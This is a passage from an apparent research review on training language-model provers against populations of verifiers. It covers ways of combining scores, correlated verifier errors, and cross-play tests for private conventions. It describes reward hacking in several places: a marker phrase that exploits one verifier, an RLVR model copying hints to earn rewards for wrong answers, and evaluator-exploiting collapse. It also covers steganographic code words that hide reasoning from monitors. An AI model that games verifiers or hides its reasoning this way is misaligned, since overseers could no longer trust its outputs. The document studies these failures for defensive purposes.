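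The senders also don't need to share a language. Suppose one uses "4 7" for a car and another uses "9 2". A receiver that hears both can learn both, and neither sender gains by changing. The senders do worse only if their messages clash. If one uses "4 7" for a car and the other uses it for a dog, and both objects are equally common, the receiver can do no better than give each a probability of 0.5. In Michel and colleagues' experiments, clashes were easy to avoid because there were about ten trillion possible messages.

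A high success rate can therefore hide disagreement about meaning. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) measured how often agents earned the reward even though the receiver's response was not the one the sender intended. In a group of three agents, such cases made up 44% of successes after 100 episodes and 2% after 10,000. These figures cover only one kind of group, so they don't show how much the third agent contributed.

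### Training each receiver on one sender

Michel and colleagues proposed a change called partitioning. Each agent has a sender and a receiver, and the receiver trains only on messages from its own agent's sender. The senders still earn rewards from other agents' receivers.

When agent A's sender plays with agent B's receiver, only A's sender learns from the result. It therefore has to move towards the language that B's receiver already understands, which is the language of B's own sender. Each sender's objective has one part for communicating with its own receiver and another for being understood by the others. The extra calculation lengthened training by only about 5%.

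To test the idea, the researchers arranged 20 agents in a ring and trained each one with itself and its two neighbours. They then measured how well agents that had never trained together could communicate. They used two sets of objects, one with four attributes that each had ten possible values and one made up of ImageNet images.

| Objects | Training | Accuracy with training partners | Accuracy with new partners |
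|---|---|---:|---:|
| Images | Ordinary | 97.1% | 5.4% |
| Images | Partitioned | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| Attributes | Ordinary | 99.9% | 7.8% |
| Attributes | Partitioned | 99.8% | 40.4% |

On images, ordinary training failed for agents two or more places apart on the ring, while partitioned agents on opposite sides still reached about 95% accuracy. In ordinary training, agents began to overfit to their neighbours after about ten passes through the data, and their accuracy with the rest of the ring then fell. Pairs varied widely around the 40.4% average for attributes, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points.

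The ring is a deliberately extreme case. When each agent trained with four neighbours on the attribute task, ordinary training reached 79.7% with new partners and partitioned training reached 99.7%. With six neighbours, they reached 98.1% and 99.9%. Ordinary training can therefore produce a shared language if each receiver hears enough senders. The argument about ideal readers does not predict this, because it leaves out the difficulty of learning seven languages at once. The receivers' limited learning ability probably pushes senders towards a shared language in a way that perfect receivers would not.

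Partitioning also affected structure. When all agents trained with one another, populations of 3 and 20 had about the same topographic similarity. Partitioned populations of 20 scored about 10 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than partitioned populations of 5. In populations of 10, the advantage began to shrink when receivers had even a 10% chance of learning from other senders.

The "new partners" in this test came from the same population and were connected through agents that had trained together. Partitioning spread one language around the ring, but the method does not determine which one. Two partitioned populations trained separately could develop mutually unintelligible languages, so cross-play between separate runs would be a harder test.

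### The value of slow listeners

Rita and colleagues found that populations worked better when their members learned at different speeds. They controlled speed by giving each agent its own probability of updating its weights after a game. In groups of two speakers and two listeners, speakers that learned faster than the listeners agreed more closely with each other, used more consistent messages and had more structured languages. When the listeners learned faster, the effects reversed. The overall learning speed made little difference.

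A listener that learns quickly comes close to the ideal listener, which can decode any unambiguous code. If the listener learns slowly, it barely changes between speaker updates, so the speaker has to find messages it already decodes well.

In larger populations, Rita and colleagues drew each agent's update probability at random from a wide range. Growing these mixed-speed populations from 2 to 20 speakers and listeners raised topographic similarity by an average of 22%, but the gain nearly disappeared when the researchers halved the spread of the distribution. Speakers in the larger populations also came close to perfect agreement, and results varied less between runs. The large populations still did worse than the best group of two speakers and two listeners, which had a well-chosen difference in speed.

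They suggest that a few very slow listeners act as a bottleneck and force the speakers to use simple codes, but they did not isolate those listeners to check. Pairing each speaker with many listeners had a similar effect to slowing the listeners down, because each listener then plays and learns less often. This suggests that Li and Bowling's small gain from adding listeners without resets may have come partly from slower learning.

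### Frozen partners and partners that learn

These methods differ in whether a partner learns from the agent it is playing with. In Fictitious Co-Play the partner does not learn at all, and in partitioned training the receiver learns only from its own sender. In ordinary population training, and in Lupu and colleagues' design, agents and partners adapt to each other. Several partners can then settle on the same private convention, in which case the population offers little more variety than a single partner.

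Strouse and colleagues' results don't show how much freezing alone contributed. Their frozen pool did much better with people than their population of 32 agents that learned together, but the frozen pool also contained less skilled partners, and it lost a large part of its advantage without them. Strouse and colleagues did not test a pool with the same range of skill whose members kept learning. The partitioning experiment is cleaner evidence because Michel and colleagues changed only which sender each receiver learned from.

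The frozen verifier in each round of prover-verifier training is an extreme case of a slow listener. The next verifier resembles a receiver in ordinary population training because it learns from the stored solutions of every earlier prover. Nothing in that step makes the provers write more alike.

### What carries over to a population of verifiers

The argument about ideal readers applies most directly to verifiers. An ideal verifier trained to predict correctness would give each solution the probability that solutions like it are correct in the training data. Two such verifiers trained on the same data would give the same scores, so the second would add nothing to the prover's reward. Real verifiers fall short of this ideal, and a population can help only to the extent that its members fall short in different ways. Verifiers that share their data, size and starting weights and differ only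 in seed are likely to vary the least.

Seeds probably matter even less for language models than for Overcooked agents. Overcooked agents start from different random weights, which can be enough to make one circle clockwise and another anticlockwise. Verifiers that start from the same pretrained weights share any biases in those weights, just as successive reset verifiers do.

The same pretraining also makes entirely private codes less likely than in a signalling game, because the prover and every verifier start with a shared human language. *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language* (2021) explored a middle ground by tying the agents' messages to human language and testing the agents with unseen partners and with people. It argues that fixed populations struggle because their diversity is hard to maintain, a problem that a shared language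 alone would not solve.

In a signalling game, the listener knows about the object only from the message, and any code that identifies the object is right. A verifier, however, can read the problem itself, and its training labels come from known answers. It can therefore score a solution correctly by checking the working, without a private code, although relying on a tell may fit the labels just as well.

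Overcooked partners share one reward, so an agent has no reason to deceive them. A sneaky prover, however, may learn to exploit a frozen verifier's errors. Using several frozen verifiers makes this harder if their errors differ, but they can't correct an error they all share unless they are unfrozen and trained on new wrong solutions.

Partitioning keeps a verifier from learning from the prover it rewards, so that the two don't develop a private convention, but the verifier needs to learn from that prover's wrong solutions to resist its tricks. One possible compromise is to train each verifier on wrong solutions from many provers, including the one it will score, while leaving out that prover's correct solutions. The verifier could then learn the tricks without learning the prover's notation for honest work, but it might also learn to reject the prover's style altogether. None of the game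 experiments includes a deceptive speaker, so they do not show how to balance these aims.

An Overcooked agent can watch which way its partner walks and follow, but a prover writes one solution without seeing which verifier will read it, so it cannot use a different code for each. This should favour solutions that all the verifiers accept. However, a solution can contain several signals at once, whereas a player in the lever game can pull only one lever. If one verifier favours numbered steps and another favours an ending that restates the question, the prover can include both. Averaging the verifiers' scores would then reward the prover for combining such signals instead of training it to drop them.

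The strong effect of less skilled partners in Overcooked is harder to apply to prover-verifier training. A cook paired with an untrained partner can still learn to deliver soup almost alone, but a prover can learn nothing from a verifier that scores at random. A partly trained verifier may be more useful, since it can follow ordinary working but has had less time to learn the habits of earlier provers. The Overcooked results make such verifiers worth trying, although they may also be easier to fool.

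## Training one language-model prover against several verifiers

A prover that trains against several verifiers gets one reward for each solution, so researchers have to combine the verifiers' scores. They also have to choose how the verifiers differ and whether to keep training them alongside the prover.

The easiest way to vary verifiers is to change the random seed, which changes the order of the training examples and the initial values of the few weights that don't come from pretraining. Verifiers can also train on different data, such as the stored solutions of different earlier provers. They can differ in size or come from different model families, such as Llama and Qwen. A single model can also act as several verifiers by answering different prompts, such as "Is the answer correct?" and "Does every step follow?", although it will probably miss the same kinds of errors under every prompt.

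### Turning several scores into one reward

Let V₁, …, Vₙ be the scores that n verifiers give the same solution, and let V̄ be their average. The reward R can be any of the following:

- Mean: R = V̄ = (1/n) Σᵢ Vᵢ
- Median: R = the middle score
- Minimum: R = minᵢ Vᵢ
- Mean minus a variance penalty: R = V̄ − λ · (1/n) Σᵢ (Vᵢ − V̄)², where λ sets the size of the penalty
- Mean minus the standard deviation: R = V̄ − √((1/n) Σᵢ (Vᵢ − V̄)²)
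- Random draw: R = Vᵢ for one verifier i picked at random

Picking one verifier at random gives the same average reward as taking the mean over all of them, and only one verifier has to score each solution. However, the reward is noisier, because the same solution can score well or badly depending on which verifier is picked.

Most of these rules need scores on a common scale, but training on comparisons alone leaves the overall level of a verifier's scores arbitrary. If one verifier scores two solutions at 1 and 0 and another scores them at 11 and 10, the minimum always comes from the first verifier, and the second has no influence. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevented this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a term to the loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. Kirchner and colleagues' verifier loss already contains a similar term, so their verifiers could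 probably be combined with little change.

### A marker phrase that one verifier trusts

In this invented example, a prover can write a correct solution to the paint problem in two ways. Every verifier accepts a plain derivation at a rate of 0.80. The other version uses a marker phrase that one verifier has come to trust. That verifier accepts it at a rate of 0.95, while the rest accept it at 0.60. Taking these rates as scores and averaging over n verifiers, the marker phrase earns

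0.60 + 0.35/n

With one verifier, the phrase scores 0.95, higher than the plain derivation. With two verifiers, it scores 0.775, lower than the plain derivation, and with five it scores 0.67.

Adding verifiers helps here only because the new ones don't have the flaw. If a share s of the verifiers has this flaw, the phrase scores 0.60 + 0.35s, which is more than 0.80 once s exceeds about 0.57. Three flawed verifiers out of five are enough to pass 0.80, and so are 60 out of 100. The other rules change this threshold.

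| Rule | The marker phrase wins if the flawed share is |
|---|---|
| Median | Above 0.50 |
| Mean, or a random draw on average | Above 0.57 |
| Mean minus half the variance | Above 0.61 |
| Mean minus the standard deviation | Above 0.89 |
| Minimum | 1.00 (every verifier has the flaw) |

One bad verifier can determine the minimum score, even though taking the minimum looks safest. Suppose that one of the four sound verifiers in a group of five gives plain derivations only 0.55. The minimum is then 0.55 for the plain derivation and 0.60 for the marker phrase, so the phrase scores higher. The mean is still higher for the plain derivation, at 0.75 compared with 0.67.

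The example also assumes that the phrase lowers the other verifiers' scores. If the prover can add it to a plain derivation and the others still score the solution 0.80, the mean with n verifiers becomes 0.80 + 0.15/n, so the phrase always raises the mean, though by less as n grows. The median (with three or more verifiers) and the minimum stay at 0.80, so they neither encourage nor discourage the phrase. With five verifiers, only the mean minus the standard deviation, which falls to 0.77, discourages it.

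All of this depends on the prover being unable to predict which verifier will score its solution. If each verifier rewards a different phrase and the prover can predict which verifier it will get, it can use that verifier's phrase each time and earn 0.95 with any number of verifiers. This could happen under random draws if each verifier scored a different topic, or if the prover trained with one verifier for a long stretch before moving to the next. Drawing the verifier after the prover has written its solution, and redrawing often, avoids the problem.

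The protection also disappears if the verifiers keep learning from the prover until they all treat the phrase as evidence of correctness, as learning partners can in the games. The flawed share then reaches 1, and no rule in the table helps. Freezing the verifiers during a round delays this, but they can still converge on the same error between rounds if they all train on the same stored solutions.

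### What reward-model ensembles achieved

The closest large body of evidence on language models comes from RLHF experiments in which a policy trains against an ensemble of reward models. The reward models are frozen, so these experiments are mainly about how the policy exploits their errors. The two best-known studies date from 2023 and used models much smaller than current ones.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) built ensembles of five reward models with the same pretrained weights and training data but different random seeds. As in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, a seven-billion-parameter model supplied the preference labels and the gold reward. In some experiments, they made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement between human raters.

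They first used the ensembles to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt. Compared with the average single reward model, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, selecting by the ensemble's mean score eventually gave worse answers as the number of candidates grew, but selecting by the minimum score or with the variance penalty did not.

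In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced this problem but did not remove it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 for moving away from the starting policy removed it. With a single reward model, removing it required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the gold reward. Ensembles of four did better than ensembles of three, but a fifth member added little.

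This design favors ensembles. The model that provided the labels also judged the results, so any bias in its preferences counted as correct. The reward models could err because of noise, limited size or limited data, but learning a bias that all the labels shared did not count as an error.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks and were less optimistic. They also tested whether it matters if the members of an ensemble differ from pretraining onward or only from fine-tuning. They pretrained five models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to three billion parameters, varying only the seed, which also determined the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

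The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary validation data, but they disagreed about the answers that optimisation produced. When one reward model picked the best of several answers, models with the same pretraining seed overrated that answer, while models with other pretraining seeds scored it significantly lower. On two of the tasks, two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. This resembles the gap between self-play and cross-play scores. Models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed showed only part of this gap.

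The ensembles followed the same pattern. The largest reward models were used to choose among candidate summaries of online posts. A larger evaluation model preferred the chosen summary to one from the starting policy at the following rates.

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---:|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean score | 87.3% |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean score | 90.0% |

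Eisenstein and colleagues found that the evaluation model's scores sometimes fell during reinforcement learning while the training reward rose. This happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles of reward models pretrained from different seeds. The result supports the expectation that verifiers sharing one pretrained model make a weak population.

The two studies disagree about the best rule. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between rules. The mean was the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse. More cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on the summarising task. In Coste and colleagues' main experiments, which used reward models of 44 million parameters, the mean failed when the labels were noisy. Cautious rules therefore seem most useful when individual verifiers are unreliable, and less useful when the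 verifiers are good but share the same errors.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also found five habits that their ensembles did not prevent. When they trained an assistant to be helpful, about 50% of its answers were written as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. The post summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. In a separate task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which leaves fewer facts to get wrong. All the ensemble members rewarded these changes, so averaging their scores made no difference.

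More recent experiments with judges from different model families had the same problem. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a four-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths problems without using the known answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?". With the model as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and call it the only logical conclusion.

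Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators: the model itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Averaging logarithms is slightly stricter than averaging probabilities. In the invented example, it would raise the threshold for the marker phrase from 0.57 to 0.63. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the model found empty patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted. Showing the evaluator the true answer to 1% of the training problems prevented most of the collapse.

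That result is encouraging for prover-verifier training, which uses known answers throughout. But checking against known answers can't reveal a private shorthand that appears only in correct solutions.

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied which of a judge's errors spread to new questions. They trained two models of seven to eight billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for an abstention. When Yue and Vance made the judges strict enough to accept only 35% of the untrained model's answers, the judges rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. The models then abstained on most such questions, including new ones they had answered correctly before training.

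A majority vote of five judges, set to be equally strict, did not help. The training questions asked for twelve former-state capitals that the model knew, and the vote rejected its correct answers to ten or eleven of them. The two models trained with the vote later refused to give 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known, about as bad as after training with one judge. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three other judges also rejected it 76–88% of the time.

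Other errors hardly carry over to new questions. Yue and Vance built a grader that rewarded an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern to learn. The trained models memorised the wrong answers that were rewarded, but on new questions the grader rewarded their wrong answers no more often than chance. By contrast, a grader that favoured long answers led to longer answers on new questions in all eight runs.

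If provers behave like the models in this experiment, averaging over verifiers will mainly remove scattered errors, which would have affected only single problems anyway. Errors that the verifiers share about a kind of problem or a style of writing, including a marker phrase, would survive the averaging and spread to other problems. The models in this experiment wrote only short answers, so extending the result to full solutions is an inference.

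### How many independent verifiers a group is worth

The value of a group depends on how strongly its members' errors correlate. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a formula from survey statistics for the number of independent judges that would give an equally reliable average:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, and the formula assumes that all the judges' errors have the same variance. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten language-model judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than five. Hossain and colleagues found stronger dependence among the most accurate frontier models they tested, including models from different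 providers.

A penalty for disagreement cannot solve this. Afrin and Shihab split each judge's error into a part c that all the judges share and a part uᵢ that belongs to one judge. When the uᵢ are independent and vary equally, the variance of the average error is

Var(c) + Var(u)/n

Adding verifiers shrinks only the second term. Disagreement between verifiers depends only on u, so they can agree closely and all be wrong. Afrin and Shihab also prove that c cannot be determined from the verifiers' scores alone. If every verifier overrates solutions with a certain phrase by the same amount, the scores are the same as if those solutions really were better. Telling the two cases apart requires outside information, such as known answers or a different kind of checker.

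### Choosing verifiers from other families

One way to lower the correlation is to choose models with different origins. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested how well 37 models judged their own solutions, those from their own family and those from other families, using nine sets of problems. They measured verifier gain, the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all the solver's solutions that are correct. If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the solutions a verifier accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

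Gains from verification were smallest when models checked their own solutions and generally largest when they checked solutions from other model families. Verifiers accepted more wrong solutions when the solver's solutions resembled their own. In the two Qwen families that Lu and colleagues compared before and after training for reasoning, models became better at checking other families' solutions but accepted more of their own wrong ones. Verification helped more on mathematics and logic problems than on factual questions.

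Some of the advantage may come from the solvers. A strong model's own solutions are mostly right already, which leaves less to gain, and its remaining mistakes may be hard for any verifier to spot. Lu and colleagues also counted a base model and its post-trained version as separate families, so some "cross-family" pairs were closely related models. They used verifiers only to select finished solutions and didn't train any solver to fool them, so the results don't show how long the advantage would last under such training.

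Still, the results suggest choosing verifiers from outside the prover's family, which fits Kirchner and colleagues' warning about verifiers that closely resemble the prover. Kim and Lee already paired Llama provers with a Qwen verifier, but they used only one verifier.

The verifiers also need to differ from one another. Three Qwen verifiers might all differ from a Llama prover and still miss the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors when they have the same developer or base architecture, and when they are individually accurate. Picking the most accurate model from each family may therefore lose some of the independence that mixing families was meant to provide. Researchers could check this before training by having candidate verifiers judge the same set of solutions, already known to be right or wrong, and counting how often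 they misjudge the same ones.

### Three listeners and one listener

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a verifier population for legibility. Its speaker, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, writes out its reasoning and an answer. The researchers cut the reasoning off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines, and three listener models, from the Qwen, Phi and Ministral families, continue from each point. The reward is the number of continuations that reach the speaker's answer, so the maximum is nine. Unlike verifiers, the listeners don't judge whether the answer is correct, and they could all reach the same wrong one.

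Training on this reward alone lowered accuracy, and when a reward for correct answers was added, the speaker made little progress on either objective. Sivakumaran and colleagues therefore trained for correctness separately, using a small set of additional weights that they later merged into the speaker.

They compared their three-family group with three copies of the speaker and with a single listener drawn at random. Their main measure was how honestly the speaker reported the influence of a hint. They added a hint suggesting an answer to each question and, when it changed the speaker's answer, counted how often the speaker's explanation credited the hint. The table gives the results on two benchmarks, BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) and the logic puzzles of ZebraLogicBench (ZLB).

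| Listeners in training | BBEH accuracy | BBEH hint credited | ZLB accuracy | ZLB hint credited |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original model) | 31.3% | 56.7% | 32.6% | 67.3% |
| Three families | 33.3% | 59.3% | 35.7% | 70.1% |
| Three copies of the speaker | 33.6% | 57.3% | 35.4% | 68.0% |
| One drawn at random | 29.2% | 56.1% | 32.0% | 68.5% |

Listeners from three different families did best at crediting hints, but three copies of the speaker did just as well on accuracy. The differences are small, and the BBEH test has only 120 questions, so one percentage point is about one question. Using one randomly drawn listener gave a weak result. If the draw was repeated for each solution, the average reward would favour the same solutions as the full group, so the likely cause would be the extra noise. That would count against using random draws to save compute.

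Sivakumaran and colleagues also had another language model rate how easy the reasoning was to follow. Training with listeners from three families raised the average rating from about 93.2 to 94.1, while training only for correct answers lowered it to 91.1. They did not report ratings for the three copies or the single listener, so these results don't show that the number or variety of listeners caused the gain.

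No published experiment appears to have varied the number or diversity of verifiers and measured the effect on legibility. A useful comparison would train the same prover with one verifier, with several that differ only in seed, and with several from different families. It would also need to hold total verifier training constant, since a group might otherwise do better only because it received more training.

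### What more verifiers cost

Small verifiers add relatively little computation to training. Kirchner and colleagues often used verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. If compute is divided between model size and data in the usual way, such a verifier has about a thirtieth of the prover's parameters. Five of them would then need roughly a sixth as much computation to read a solution as the prover needs to write it. Each verifier must also be trained again in every round.

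The compute required rises quickly when the checkers generate text. Sivakumaran and colleagues' method needs models as large as the speaker to generate nine continuations for every solution. This extra compute is needed only during training, because the finished speaker runs without the checkers.

Creating diversity from pretraining takes a lot of compute if researchers pretrain the models themselves, as Eisenstein and colleagues did. Using open models from different developers avoids this. Other ways to build an ensemble also take less compute, and *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several of them. Members can share one network and differ only in their final layer or in small sets of added weights, or researchers can average the weights of several models into one. Ensembles with added weights reportedly resist exploitation better than those with separate final layers. But members that share a network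 also share most of its blind spots, and an averaged model is still a single verifier whose errors a prover can learn.

Adding more verifiers of the same kind brings little benefit for the extra computation. At the correlation of 0.21 that Hossain and colleagues measured, three verifiers are equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones, and ten are equivalent to 3.5. Going from three to ten more than triples the computation but adds the equivalent of only 1.4 independent verifiers. Three verifiers with a correlation of 0.05 would be equivalent to 2.7, so it probably makes more sense to look for a few verifiers that make different mistakes than to add more of the same kind.

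## How to test a prover on checkers it has never met

Whether a prover trains with one verifier or five, its training score can rise because its solutions become clearer or because it learns a convention that only its training verifiers understand. To tell which happened, researchers need to test its solutions on a checker that was not used in training.

### A reward that rises while the answers get worse

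*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that a training score can be a poor measure of correctness. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check decides whether a model's answer earns a reward. In the paper's task, a small language model replaces each of six digits with a pair of digits. For example, if the rule turns 1 into 21 and 2 into 11, the input 122112 becomes 21 11 11 21 21 11. An answer is correct only if all twelve digits are right, but the verifier checks only the last two.

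Every prompt also contained a hint with the right final pair and at least one error in the first ten digits, so a model that copied the hint received the full reward for a wrong answer. Moya and colleagues first trained the model on examples of correct answers, copied hints and answers with a wrong last digit. They then used reinforcement learning for 20 rounds, with the verifier's reward as the only signal. The share of answers the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

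They also proved that no analysis of the training data could have guaranteed a warning. The same verifier could produce the same data in two different worlds, one where every answer it accepts is correct and one where some are wrong. Because the prompts, answers, rewards and weight updates are the same in both, an alarm based on them goes off equally often in both. Even someone who knows that some accepted answers are wrong cannot reliably pick them out from these data. No adjustment to training that uses only these data is sure to reduce the errors without also reducing correct answers. Knowledge of the task can help distinguish the two worlds, as can checking some of the answers another way.

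Moya and colleagues call such checks audits. An audit reveals whether an accepted answer is really correct. In each round, they estimated g, the change in the model's weights that would most increase acceptance, and used the audits to estimate h, the change that would most increase accepted errors. They then moved the weights against

v = h − (g·h / ‖g‖²) g

The vector v is h minus its component along g. A small enough step against v leaves acceptance unchanged, so accepted errors can fall only if accepted correct answers rise. They also tried moving against h itself.

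| Training | Accepted answers audited | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Before reinforcement learning | None | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Verifier's reward only | None | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| With projected correction | All | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| With projected correction | About a quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| With unprojected correction | All | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| With unprojected correction | About a quarter | 99.5% | 96.1% |

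The audits produced the gains, and the projection mainly sped them up. After five rounds with full auditing, correctness was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took about 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for all of them. However, the hint made the wrong answer unusually easy to find, and the audits were always correct.

The model in this experiment exploited an error, and any reader who checked the first ten digits would notice it. Prover-verifier training would also catch it by comparing final answers with known ones, but that comparison can't reveal a private shorthand. The argument about two worlds therefore seems to apply to private conventions. A prover whose solutions everyone can read could produce the same answers, scores and updates as one whose solutions only its verifier can read. An outside reader's judgements would serve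 as the audits, but if they affected the prover's reward, that reader would become another training verifier.

### The cross-play table

Researchers who train game-playing agents look for private conventions by pairing agents from separate runs and putting the scores in a grid, as Hu and colleagues did for Hanabi. For provers and verifiers, each row is a prover, each column is a verifier, and the diagonal holds the pairs that trained together. Each entry can be the verifier's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct solutions it accepts and the share of wrong solutions it rejects. Guessing gives 0.50. Here is an invented table for three runs.

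| | Verifier A | Verifier B | Verifier C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prover A | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Prover B | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Prover C | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.91 |

The average on the diagonal is 0.91 and the average of the other entries is 0.635. With aᵢⱼ for the entry in row i and column j, and n runs, the gap is

(1/n) Σᵢ aᵢᵢ − (1/(n(n − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} aᵢⱼ

which is 0.275 here. Weak verifiers can't explain it, because each does well with its own prover. Nor are the solutions impossible to judge, because one verifier judges each prover's solutions well. Each pair's success must depend on something that the other pairs don't share. That could be a private convention or a tell, such as numbered steps that go with correct solutions in run A but not in run B.

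A low column suggests a poor verifier, and a low row suggests a prover whose solutions are hard for every verifier to judge. If the runs form groups that score well within the group but badly with other groups, the runs in each group may have settled on the same convention. A table with no pattern is somewhat encouraging. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports such a table for simulated drivers from five seeds. They did about as well when paired with drivers from other seeds as with drivers from their own, so they had not developed conventions specific to a seed.

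*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) groups agents by dividing their two cross-play scores by their two self-play scores:

s(i, j) = (aᵢⱼ + aⱼᵢ) / (aᵢᵢ + aⱼⱼ)

For runs A and B in the invented table, this ratio is 1.24/1.82, or 0.68. It is that high only because a verifier that guesses already scores 0.50. Subtracting 0.50 from every entry lowers the ratio to 0.29. A high ratio can also hide failure. When two agents score zero both together and apart, the ratio is undefined, and the method sets it to 1 because both agents failed equally. Any summary of the table should therefore appear alongside the raw table.

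Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, offer further precautions from their work on games. They discard agents that do badly even with their own partners, since these would lower the cross-play average for reasons unrelated to conventions. Half of their 22 versions of the training code failed this requirement. They also warn against treating every entry as independent evidence, because eight runs give 56 off-diagonal entries and one bad prover lowers seven of them. To calculate error bars, they use each run in only one pairing, for example prover A with verifier B and prover C with verifier D. Cross-play scores also tend to cluster around several values, so two or three runs may miss some clusters.

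For Kirchner and colleagues' training, the diagonal should pair the prover with the verifier that rewarded it in the final round, even though that verifier never trained on the prover's solutions.

### Allowing for unequal skill

A held-out checker may do worse than the trained verifier because it is worse at mathematics, or because the prover and the trained verifier share a private convention. Comparing the checker and the verifier on reference solutions, which neither the prover nor its training run produced, helps to tell these causes apart. The figures in this invented example are balanced accuracies.

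| Checker | Prover's solutions | Reference solutions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trained verifier | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Held-out checker | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gap | 0.12 | 0.04 |

The raw gap on the prover's solutions is 0.12. The trained verifier is also 0.04 better on the reference solutions, which is an estimate of its advantage in general skill. The excess gap is the difference between the two:

(0.92 − 0.80) − (0.84 − 0.80) = 0.08

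Comparing along the rows gives the same figure. The trained verifier is 0.08 better on its own prover's solutions than on the reference solutions, while the held-out checker is equally good on both.

A similar measure exists for steganography, the practice of hiding information in ordinary-looking text. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) compares a receiver who may know the code with an outsider who does not. It measures how much a message improves each one's performance on a task, then subtracts the outsider's gain from the receiver's. Its baseline is performance without the message, whereas the excess gap uses performance on reference solutions.

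One test of the measure used language models that tracked whether a coin showed heads or tails. One model reasoned normally. Another learned to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and a third could also use "East" and "West". When the normal model read the third model's reasoning, it missed 92% of the benefit that the third model got from it. The Sun-and-Moon model, which had not learned two of the third model's code words, missed only 29%. The normal model also faced just two unfamiliar code words when it read the Sun-and-Moon model's reasoning, but it missed 70% of the benefit. The number of unfamiliar words therefore doesn't reliably predict how much a reader will miss, so counting them is a poor substitute for testing the reader.

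Subtracting a baseline does not fully correct for differences in skill. Anwar and colleagues found negative gaps when the outsider was weaker and the reasoning was lightly encoded, because the weaker model had more to gain from seeing any reasoning at all. A positive gap can also arise just because the outsider is less capable. They recommend repeating the test with several outsiders of different ability, and trusting a gap more if it persists with strong ones. This advice also applies to the excess gap. The reference solutions should also cover the same problems and contain errors that are about as hard to find. Otherwise, the 0.04 may be a bad estimate of the difference in skill.

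An excess gap of 0.08 still has several possible causes. The trained verifier may use a private convention, rely on a tell, or have learned where this kind of prover usually makes mistakes. An exploited error lowers the gap instead. If the prover had found wrong solutions that only its own verifier accepts, that verifier's score might fall to 0.70 while the held-out checker's stayed at 0.80, making the excess gap −0.14. The effects of a private convention and an exploited error could cancel out, so it helps to report the acceptance rate for correct solutions and the rejection rate for wrong ones separately.

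Sample size matters because the measure combines four uncertain estimates. If each checker judges 100 solutions of each kind, half of them wrong, and the errors in the four estimates are independent, the standard error of the excess gap is about 0.07, nearly as large as the gap itself. With 1,000 solutions of each kind, it is about 0.023. Neither standard error includes variation between training runs.

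### Why the test needs wrong solutions

A test with only correct solutions can't distinguish a good checker from one that accepts everything, and a test with only wrong solutions can't distinguish it from one that rejects everything. Ordinary accuracy has nearly the same problem when most of the helpful prover's solutions are correct. If 95% of them are, a checker that accepts everything has an accuracy of 95% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

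Lu and colleagues found that reporting only accuracy can mislead in practice too. Models that were better at solving problems were also more accurate verifiers, but they more often accepted wrong solutions written by themselves or by models in their own family.

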